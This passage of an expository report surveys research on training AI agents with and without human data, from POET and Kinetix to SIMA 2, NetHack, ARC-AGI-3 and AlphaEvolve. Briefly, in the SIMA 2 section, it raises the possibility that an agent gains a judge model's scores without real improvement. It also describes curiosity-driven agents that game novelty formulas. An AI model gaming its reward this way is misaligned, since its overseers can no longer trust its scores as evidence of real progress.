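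Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonist on mazes that people had drawn. It solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder one in 18%. An agent trained on random mazes solved neither, and one trained against a designer rewarded only for making it fail solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts. The rule overlooks mazes that are solvable but too hard for both players, because their regret is also 0. Like POET, the method searches only the space that its developers provide, which here was a small grid with movable walls.

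### Kinetix and the limits of random variety

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) offers a much larger space of worlds. It is a two-dimensional physics simulator whose scenes are made only of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. Joints can have motors, and the agent controls every motor and thruster in the scene. From these parts, one program can generate walking robots, grasping arms, cars, pinball tables and many scenes that don't resemble anything familiar. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one.

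The agent started from random weights and trained for five billion steps on levels drawn from tens of millions that the program had generated. Many of these were impossible or trivial, so the system regularly tried 12,288 random levels and kept the 1,024 with the highest

learnability = p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25 and one that it solves a tenth of the time scores 0.09, while a level that it always or never solves scores 0.

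Matthews and colleagues then tested the agent on 74 levels that people had designed and that it had not trained on. It solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones, but it improved slowly and unevenly on the large levels, which have the most parts. The researchers suspect that random scenes with more parts are more often impossible to solve, which leaves the agent less to learn from. An agent trained on large levels without the learnability filter did worse than one that acted at random.

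The agent was more useful as a starting point for further training. On the large levels, it learned faster overall than new agents did, although it was slower on one. The clearest case was Car-Ramp, where a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Backing away lowers the reward at first, and agents trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent succeeded about 5% of the time before training on the level and became reliable after a little training.

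Car-Ramp bears directly on the argument that agents need human data to explore. The agent needed a prior that made success possible, and it got one from random physics puzzles. But Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only two of the 74 levels, and the comparison leaves out the five billion steps the general agent had already taken.

They also tried two established ways of choosing levels, PLR and ACCEL, which edits existing levels somewhat as POET does. Neither did better than picking levels at random. These methods had worked in mazes and obstacle courses but failed in a more varied world, where a random change is less likely to produce a useful task. Learnability worked better, but it measures only whether a task is at the right difficulty.

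### Why "interesting" resists a formula

A task can have the right difficulty and still be pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly learns to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so a rule that rewards learning progress will keep selecting more of them.

Researchers have proposed many formulas for novelty and curiosity, but agents tend to satisfy the formula without doing anything interesting. An agent rewarded for novelty may produce thousands of trivial variations, and one rewarded for seeing things it can't predict may stare at a television showing static. People usually recognise an interesting problem when they see one, but can't say exactly how.

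*OMNI* leaves this judgement to a language model, because people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, with 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. GPT-3 predicted which tasks a person would find interesting, given a list of what the agent could already do. The system then cut the chance of training on a boring task to a thousandth of what it would have been. The agent itself started from random weights.

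| Choice of training tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By the agent's recent progress | 9 | 55 |
| By progress and GPT-3's judgement | 14 | 82 |

The agent guided by GPT-3 also learned more of the boring tasks, probably because the skills it had practised carried over. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of instruction, the same method with GPT-4 as the judge raised the number of learned tasks from four to eight.

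The Crafter test was easy for a language model because the researchers had added the boring tasks themselves. A hand-written list of the interesting ones worked about as well as GPT-3. But a language model can also judge tasks nobody has listed. In a simulated kitchen, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 propose new tasks and write the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned more tasks this way than when tasks were composed at random. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model also writes the environment's code, then compares each new task with similar earlier ones and judges whether it is interestingly different.

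Writing worlds as code removes the limit that held back POET, because a program can describe any world a computer can simulate. But nearly all possible programs would make useless training worlds, so expanding the space makes training depend more on the judge that picks the worlds.

### What the AdA researchers concluded

Several of the researchers who had worked on AdA drew a general conclusion from this problem in a 2024 position paper. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's product number T after seeing the first t products. The two conditions are then:

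Novel: for any t and any T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that something less predictable is always still to come, and learnability means that seeing more of the past helps to predict it. A television showing static fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has learned that it is random noise has nothing more to discover. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, the observer keeps being surprised, but the learnability condition fails because what has already been shown doesn't help to predict what comes next.

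By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended within one game, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. AdA was broader, but it was open-ended for only about a month of training, after which the novelty of its abilities began to level off. Hughes and colleagues blame both the limited richness of XLand and the size of AdA's network. They expect POET to stall as well, once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings allow.

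The human-data view predicts this levelling off, but the result doesn't show that only human data could prevent it. The network's size was part of the cause, and a richer generator might have delayed the levelling off. Hughes and colleagues also accept that biological evolution was open-ended without human guidance.

Their case for human data is more practical. There are too many possible tasks to search blindly, and a system that endlessly discovered new things of no use to people would be a poor route to useful AI. They argue that "foundation models provide the missing ingredient required for domain-general open-endedness". Foundation models, such as language models, are large networks pretrained on broad data, and they have learned what people find interesting. The researchers do not think such models are open-ended by themselves, because a fixed dataset eventually runs out of surprises.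 They want to use a pretrained model to guide the search, while trial and error produces new knowledge.

### Worlds learned from video

A pretrained model can also replace the simulator. *Genie* (2024), led by Google DeepMind, introduced a world model with 11 billion weights that learned from Internet videos. A user gives it an image, and it generates a scene frame by frame as the user acts in it. The videos had no record of which buttons people had pressed, so the model had to infer a set of actions that could explain the changes between frames.

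Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 that December as a source of unlimited training environments for general agents. It could turn a single image into a 3D world that a person or an agent could explore with a keyboard and mouse. Genie 3 followed in 2025 and could also start from a written description. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Genie 4 adds sound and was open only to selected testers. According to *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026), Gemini models work in the background to keep each world consistent, but longer sessions still have visible errors.

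Some of what such worlds contain doesn't come from people. A video of a river mostly records nature, even though somebody chose to film it. But a video of someone playing a game or cooking records what people do, and a model must learn what words refer to before it can turn a written description into a world. Genie 4 also uses Gemini, a model pretrained on human text.

The Genie worlds offer far more visual variety than XLand, but they don't come with goals or rewards.

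### SIMA 2: Gemini as pupil, teacher and judge

Google DeepMind used Gemini as the agent and also to supply the goals and rewards. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) started with a small Gemini model and trained it to play 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. Most of the new training data was recordings of people playing, paired with instructions or descriptions. The team then used reinforcement learning, mainly on tasks that people had suggested while exploring the games. Seven of the ten training environments were commercial games, so much of the variety came from professional designers.

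Pretraining on text and images was not enough by itself. Without the game training, the small Gemini model completed 3.2% of the test tasks in these environments and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. SIMA 2, which had the game training, came close to the level of experienced players. It could also do some things in games it had never seen. In Minecraft, it completed at least one task in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1, an earlier agent without Gemini, did so in two.

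The researchers then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not been trained on. One Gemini model can propose tasks, and another scores each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. At first SIMA 2 succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own attempts, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

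An agent trained on Gemini's scores may learn to raise those scores without getting better at the tasks, so its high scores aren't fully independent evidence of improvement. But when people instructed the agent to work its way through the game, it built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original SIMA 2 had, which makes it more likely that the improvement was real.

The SIMA Team repeated the experiment in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The two kinds of scene look quite different, but most of the tasks involved finding the way to something.

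The SIMA Team describes this as learning new skills "from scratch in a new environment". SIMA 2 learned them without demonstrations from that environment, but it started with Gemini's weights and training on a large amount of human gameplay. No network that started with random weights has yet learned this way in a Genie world.

### Where the human information went

Between POET and SIMA 2, human information entered more and more parts of the training.

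| System | World | Choice of tasks | Reward | Agent at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Five hand-picked obstacle settings | Random changes, filtered by score | Hand-written formula for walking | Random weights |
| PAIRED | Grid with movable walls | Regret | Reaching the goal | Random weights |
| Kinetix | Four kinds of physical part | Success rate | One rule for all levels | Random weights |
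| OMNI | Existing simulators | Progress and a language model | Simulator's check or GPT-4's code | Random weights |
| SIMA 2, practising alone | Commercial game or Genie 3 | People or Gemini | Gemini's score | Gemini, trained on human play |

OMNI shows that human data can shape an agent's training world even when the agent itself learns from scratch. Its agent started with random weights and had no demonstrations, but a language model pretrained on human text selected the tasks it practised. The model identified making a pickaxe as worth learning, for example, but didn't show the agent how to do it. A reward from Gemini brings in more human data, because every score reflects what Gemini has learned about human judgement.

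The systems without human data show that generated worlds can teach skills that transfer, sometimes including skills that direct training can't teach. None of them got beyond one kind of world, but the experiments were small. At the speed Matthews and colleagues report, five billion steps on medium-sized Kinetix levels take about two days on a single graphics processor. Nobody has published a comparable attempt with the budget of a leading language model, so this approach may be able to go further than these experiments suggest.

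More computation alone would not determine which tasks matter. POET, PAIRED and Kinetix settled that in advance by fixing one goal, such as reaching the end of the course. A world meant to teach everything from motor skills to science can't rely on one such goal, unless Silver is right that a simple reward is enough in a rich enough world. Ineffable Intelligence's investors promise a learner with no pretraining and no imitation, but the company could keep that promise and still use a language model to write the worlds.

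## Agents trained from scratch against language models on the same tasks

The pretraining-first view predicts that language models will win wherever exploration is hard, but few tasks have had serious attempts by both language models and agents trained from scratch. Two exceptions are NetHack, a computer game that players have written guides to for decades, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of new puzzle games that had no guides.

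### NetHack

In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon drawn in text characters, manages food and equipment, and fights or avoids monsters. Each game has a new dungeon, and death is permanent. Winning requires going down more than 50 levels and often takes tens of thousands of actions, according to *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

A contest at the 2021 NeurIPS conference invited teams to train an agent or write a bot by hand to play NetHack. The organisers' report, *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), found that hand-written bots beat deep reinforcement learning by a large margin, though none came close to winning the game. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus report that the bots' median score was more than four times as high. The winning bot, AutoAscend, chooses among strategies in order of priority, as *LuckyMera* (2023) describes.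 Piterbarg and colleagues recorded AutoAscend's games, trained networks to imitate them and added reinforcement learning. Their agents beat all earlier neural ones, but larger networks alone were not enough to match the bot.

*BALROG* (2024) tested language models on NetHack and five other games without any practice. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, the model receives instructions, a list of valid actions with short explanations, and a text description of the scene at each step. The NetHack score depends on the dungeon depth and experience level the character reached. It estimates how often human players who got that far went on to win, so a score of 20% doesn't mean the model wins 20% of its games.

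In 2024 every model was very far from solving NetHack. By July 2026 the best published game had scored 20.6%. Fox and colleagues then gave models a log of everything they had seen and done, which the models could search by writing code. The models' best single game scored 25.7%. When an agent played the same dungeon five times and kept its log between games, its best game reached 40.8%.

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, in 37,140 turns. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that Astra wrote all the software connecting it to the game and could consult reference material, including NetHack's source code, while playing.

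Astra had far more help from human knowledge and far less practice than the learned agents of 2021. But written knowledge can't fully account for its performance. Kenny notes that a model can explain NetHack's rules perfectly well and then fail to apply them, and the models Kenny tried in January were still struggling. By September, models had probably become better at keeping a plan going over thousands of steps, an ability that developers train partly by reinforcement.

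Agents trained from scratch have also improved, in games that run fast enough. One is Craftax, which combines elements of Minecraft and NetHack in a simulator built for speed. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a network with only 14 million weights for 20 billion steps, using PPO and no human data. The network learned to make armour, cast fireballs and fight its way down to the sixth dungeon level, and collected 71% of the maximum reward.

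### ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 remove most of the advantage of having read about a game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 110 of which the ARC Prize Foundation keeps private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including clicking on a cell and undoing a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only things like objects that move, collide or seem to pursue something. The designers rejected any level that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

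Ten members of the public tried each game once, without instructions, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. A typical attempt took 7.4 minutes. The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions, a, with the number h that a roughly median successful person needed:

S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%

An agent that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. This scoring puts systems that learn by long trial and error at a disadvantage, because all their practice on the game counts against them.

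Small learned agents did best in the ARC-AGI-3 preview contest in summer 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, used a small image-processing network to predict which actions would change the picture, so it wasted fewer moves on clicks that did nothing. It could learn from these changes long before it completed a level. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The runner-up, which built a map of the states it had visited, scored 6.71%. The contest allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). A person needs fewer than 50 actions for some levels.

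When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. The preview had different games and rules, so the two figures aren't comparable, but the models were plainly bad at the full benchmark. In the prompt, they were told only that they were playing a game and should win. In the table's standard set-up, a model keeps only its visible notes between moves, while in the other it also keeps its hidden reasoning. All scores are for private games.

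| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The May scores come from *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize), the July score from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), and the December scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

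ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when its reasoning was preserved and it ran at its highest effort setting. It wrote down each game's mechanics as compact rules in its own notation and used them to plan. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of its 55 games. The human testers cost about $13 per game attempted.

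Part of the rise came from better ways of running the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. *DiG-bench* (2026) suggests that the grid format had also kept models from showing some of their ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of five ARC-like games that used short strings of text instead of grids. The text versions couldn't reproduce all the spatial puzzles, so they may also have been easier.

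Entrants in ARC Prize's 2026 contest had little hardware and no internet access. Tufa Labs, which had won the preview with its small network, switched to an open language model that plays by writing and running Python, and took first prize at the June milestone. The second and third teams also used language models. Tufa Labs then won the final with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another top system, which had nine hours on one graphics processor. It had no learned exploration policy and didn't adjust any weights on the test games. The agent tried short sequences of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out.

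This is strong evidence for the pretraining-first view. It also fits Karpathy's suspicion that general procedures matter more than facts, since there were few facts to use. But developers may have trained their models on similar games. The foundation thinks this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour codes without being given them. StochasticGoose was also a weak example of learning from scratch, since it had no earlier practice at exploring. A fairer comparison would use an agent like AdA trained on millions of generated grid games, but none of the leading entries was trained this way.

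### Board games, racing and walking

Learning from scratch remains the strongest approach to many board games, and since AlphaZero and MuZero it has spread to games with hidden information. In Stratego each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see, so a good player has to bluff. Ordinary self-play can go round in circles in such games, as it can in StarCraft. DeepMind's DeepNash avoids this by changing the reward, as Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the game of Stratego with model-free multiagent reinforcement learning*. For the player's action a and the opponent's action b, the new reward is

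r′ = r − η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + η log(μ(b)/μ_ref(b))

Here π and μ are the two players' policies, π_ref and μ_ref are fixed reference versions of them, and η sets how strongly the references affect the reward. A player loses reward when it favours an action more than its reference does, and gains reward when its opponent does the same. Under this reward, self-play converges instead of cycling. DeepNash then makes the resulting policy the new reference and repeats the process, which moves it towards a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Unlike AlphaStar's reference policy, which had imitated people, DeepNash's came entirely from its own play.

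DeepNash won 84% of 50 ranked Stratego games against people on the Gravon website, which put it among the site's top three players. In 2025, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, by Sokota and colleagues, described a system that played well above the level of the best humans and cost a few thousand dollars to train. Better algorithms can therefore make self-play much cheaper, at least in a single game.

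Racing has a clear measure of success too, although designers have to add rules of conduct. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues trained Sony's GT Sophy from scratch on PlayStation consoles in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022). They rewarded progress along the track and penalised collisions and cutting corners. GT Sophy lost its first team match against four of the world's best players, then won the rematch by 104 points to 52.

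Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) did the same with a real aircraft in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Their policy trained in simulation for about 50 minutes on one workstation and won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They first corrected the simulator with measurements of physics and sensors from real flights, not data about how people fly.

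Legged robots now normally learn in simulation. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) ran thousands of simulated robots at once on a single graphics processor. A four-legged robot learned to cross flat ground in under four minutes and rough ground in about 20, and the policy worked on the real robot. Researchers often add recordings of human movement when they want a humanoid to move naturally, but a robot can learn to walk without them.

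### Why robot hands went the other way

OpenAI's robotic hand had also learned in simulation, but researchers working on robot manipulation have since turned to pretrained models. Simulating a walking robot mostly requires a good model of its body and the ground, whereas a household robot has to handle cloth, food and thousands of other objects that are hard to simulate. Someone also has to define success separately for each task, such as folding a shirt or clearing a table, and the robot has to understand what people ask for.

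In 2023 Google DeepMind's *RT-2* took a network pretrained on web images and text and trained it to output robot arm movements as tokens. In situations missing from its robot training data, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. Reinforcement learning has since returned to robotics as a second stage after pretraining. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence took a pretrained robot model and trained it further on the robot's own attempts and on human corrections, for jobs such as making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled how many the robot completed per hour.

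### A learning rule that came from experience

All the agents described so far learned by rules that people had designed. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a rule, called DiscoRL, that was itself learned. Silver, whose company Oh has since joined, was a co-author.

A DiscoRL agent outputs its policy π along with two lists of numbers, y and z, that have no fixed meaning. The list y depends on what the agent has observed, and z also depends on the action. A second network, the meta-network, looks at a stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards and produces targets for all three. The agent then adjusts its weights θ to reduce

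L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z)

where hats mark the targets and D measures how far the output is from its target. The full method adds some standard predictions of value. In ordinary reinforcement learning a person decides what the targets should be, for example that one output should estimate future reward. Here the meta-network decides, and Oh and colleagues train it by working out how a small change in its weights would alter what the agents learn, and so how much reward they go on to collect. Many agents learn in parallel in different games, and they restart from random weights now and then, so the rule has to work for beginners as well as for experts.

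After discovery on 57 Atari games, the rule produced agents that outperformed those trained by every existing rule, including MuZero's, on the same games. More importantly, it also beat MuZero on the 16 procedurally generated games of ProcGen, none of which were used in its discovery. In NetHack, another unseen game, its agent would have placed third in the 2021 challenge, without the hand-made subtasks and rewards that the leading entries used. A version discovered on 103 environments did better on unfamiliar tasks than the first version, so more varied environments helped the rule much as they had helped XLand's agents.

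DiscoRL gives new agents a learning rule but no skills, so each one still starts with random weights and needs a simulator and a reward. It does weaken the objection that learning from scratch depends on algorithms designed by people, and it offers a route to the more efficient learning that Sutton wants.

### What separates the two groups of tasks

Learning from scratch works best when simulation takes little compute, success is easy to measure, and the agent can practise the exact task it will face. Go, Stratego, racing and walking meet all three conditions. Speed also matters, because a racing drone needs new commands many times a second and a large language model is too slow to provide them. Pretrained models do better when the next task could be almost anything, as in a kitchen.

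ARC-AGI-3 easily meets the first two conditions, since its games run at about 1,000 frames per second and each level has a definite end. Language models won there because the scoring rewards quick understanding of an unfamiliar game and penalises practice. NetHack fits the pattern less well. It is a single game with a fast simulator, so agents could practise it as much as their developers could afford, yet a language model won it before any agent trained from scratch. This is probably because NetHack requires players to handle many different situations, and a given deadly one may come up only once in hundreds of attempts. Language models also won at Minecraft in October 2026, when a team of Gemini 4 Argon agents killed the game's final boss by writing 2,783 programs (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*).

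Craftax is an exception in the other direction, since a tiny network with no prior knowledge learned a long chain of varied skills there. Unlike self-play agents, language models also struggle to improve with practice. Epoch AI had three models from the first half of 2026 play a card game, Earthborne Rangers, up to 30 times, giving them the rulebook and encouraging them to take notes. They scored far below an expert and showed very little sign of improvement.

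## Whether AI for science still learns without human data

Many scientific problems suit learning from scratch as well as board games do, because a program can try answers with little compute and score them exactly. The systems researchers have built for such problems since 2020 differ most in what they learn from: a simulator or exact score, measurements of nature, or human text.

### Matrix multiplication as a single-player game

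In 2022, DeepMind published AlphaTensor, which applied AlphaZero's method to multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Computers do this constantly, for example whenever they run a neural network. The textbook method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with 8 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way that uses 7 but needs more additions. The entries can themselves be matrices, so applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

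Saving one more multiplication is useful because a program can apply a 4×4 scheme repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. For 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, it applies the scheme at five levels, so a 49-multiplication scheme takes 49⁵, or about 282 million, multiplications. A 48-multiplication scheme would take 48⁵, or about 255 million, which is almost 10% fewer.

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such schemes into a game. It starts with a three-dimensional table that has a 1 wherever an entry of the first matrix times an entry of the second contributes to an entry of the answer, and a 0 everywhere else. For 4×4 matrices, the table measures 16 × 16 × 16 and contains 64 ones. On each move the player picks three lists of numbers, u, v and w. The first two define one multiplication

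m = (u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ + …)(v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + …)

where the a's and b's are the entries of the two matrices. The list w gives the amount of m to add to each entry of the answer. The game then subtracts what this multiplication contributes from the table S:

S ← S − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

The last term is a table whose cell (i, j, k) contains uᵢvⱼwₖ. The player wins when the remaining table is all zeros, which means the moves form a correct scheme. The player loses one point per move, and running out of moves brings a further penalty based on what remains in the table. For 2×2 matrices, the textbook method takes eight moves, each removing a single 1, while Strassen's method takes seven.

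Most positions in the game allow over a trillion moves, compared with hundreds in Go. AlphaTensor therefore uses its network to sample some of these moves and a tree search to choose among them.

AlphaTensor also learned from demonstrations, although no person produced them. Because adding pieces together is easier than breaking a table into a few pieces, Fawzi and colleagues added up random pieces to make 5 million tables, each with a known solution. Training on both these tables and AlphaTensor's own games worked much better than training on either alone. In this field, a program can supply the kind of early guidance that AlphaStar had to get from human games.

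AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic it only matched Strassen's 49, though it found more than 14,000 distinct schemes. It did better with other sizes, for example cutting the count for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Google DeepMind (2022) wrote that the agent began with no knowledge of existing algorithms, which is true of its training data. But people had worked out how to represent the problem as a table, and the researchers designed the network around the table's symmetries.

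### Sorting and fusion

DeepMind used a similar method to find faster ways to sort short lists. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), an agent called AlphaDev builds a program one processor instruction at a time. It earns reward for sorting test lists correctly and for making the program short or fast. AlphaDev sorted three items with 17 instructions instead of 18, and five items with 42 instead of 46. One saving came from removing a redundant comparison. Where earlier steps guarantee that B is no larger than C, the smallest of A, B and C is the smaller of A and B. AlphaDev's routines are now part of a standard C++ library with several million users.

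Controlling a fusion reactor requires a model of the physical world, unlike matrix multiplication or sorting. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in a physics simulator to control all 19 magnetic coils of a Swiss tokamak. The policy then ran the real machine without further training, issuing commands 10,000 times a second. It could hold two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. Physicists set the goals, and the designers ended practice runs that strayed into conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) later used reinforcement learning to avoid tearing instabilities in tokamak plasma.

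### Learning from measurements of nature

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from protein shapes that laboratories had measured, mostly with X-rays, and placed in a public archive. It also compares each protein with related ones from other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts the structures that proteins form with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

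Weather models learn in much the same way from records of the atmosphere. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) trained on 39 years of these records. It predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours, and repeats this until the forecast covers ten days. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

People collected all of this data, and their choices affected it. Biologists have studied some proteins far more than others, often for medical reasons, and a physics model fills the gaps between observations in the weather records. But the position of an atom or the path of a storm doesn't depend on what anybody thinks. A network can therefore learn a great deal from this data while learning almost nothing about how people behave.

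AlphaFold and GraphCast started from random weights but did not use reinforcement learning. They learned by prediction, as GPT-3 did, which supports LeCun's view that prediction is a rich source of information whether or not the data come from people. But these models are narrow, since a protein model can't forecast rain or choose the next experiment.

### How AlphaEvolve improves programs

A language model has the breadth that AlphaFold lacks, but many of its ideas are wrong. DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) dealt with this by having a language model write short programs and a computer score them. It needed millions of attempts and could change only a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of attempts, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*. A user provides a working first program, which can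 be crude, and a function that scores programs. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with some others to serve as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. Gemini proposes changes to the chosen program.
3. The system runs the new program and scores it, often on easy tests first so that it can drop bad programs early.
4. It adds promising programs to the database, which keeps a variety of approaches as well as the highest scores.

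Gemini's weights stay fixed while better programs accumulate in the database, so the loop resembles evolution more than reinforcement learning. The scores are grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense because they measure what a program does when it runs, but the model that proposes the programs was trained on human text.

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to over 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Google also used it to schedule jobs in its data centres. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that DeepMind did not disclose how much human time, how many attempts or how much computing the results took. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid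 solutions.

In 2025, Davis also saw no evidence that AlphaEvolve would help with science outside mathematics. Researchers have since applied similar methods in other fields. Google's system for writing scientific software, published in *Nature* in 2026, also uses a language model to propose programs and a score to select them. *CVEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that discovers algorithms for processing scientific data.

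Other "AI scientists" try to automate work that has no exact score. In Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, several Gemini agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. People then test some of the winners in a laboratory. Until that test, the ranking depends on judgement learned largely from human text. Silver and Sutton's objection to human judges therefore applies to these agents too, because they may reject a good idea without recognising its value.

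The table shows where human information enters each kind of system.

| System | Demonstrations | Pretrained weights | Tasks and rewards | Simulator | Architecture and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | 5 million, made by a program | None | Fewest multiplications | Exact arithmetic | Network built for the tables; preset list of coefficients |
| AlphaDev | None | None | Correct and short or fast program | Runs the program | Network built for processor instructions |
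| Tokamak controller | None | None | Plasma shapes and currents chosen by physicists | Physics equations | Small network, for speed |
| AlphaFold 2 | None; measured protein shapes | None | Predicting the measured shape | None | Network built around geometry and related proteins |
| GraphCast | None; weather records | None | Predicting the next six hours | None, but physics helped to complete the records | Network built around a grid of the globe |
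| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | A first program | Language model | Score written by the user | Runs the program | Prompts, choice of models, rules for the database |

### The 4×4 comparison

AlphaTensor, which learned from scratch, and AlphaEvolve, which builds on a language model, both looked for faster ways to multiply 4×4 matrices, so the two approaches can be compared unusually directly. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard optimisation program, which it turned into a better search program over 15 rounds of changes. That program, rather than AlphaEvolve itself, then found a scheme with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

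Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first method to do this. But Igor Kaporin's 2024 paper *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* had already reported a 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices, with complex coefficients, found by a conventional numerical method. He also reported a 32-multiplication scheme for multiplying a 2×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix, another of the 14 sizes for which AlphaEvolve's paper lists a new record. Kaporin checked his 4×4 scheme only to the precision of computer arithmetic, whereas AlphaEvolve's is exact.

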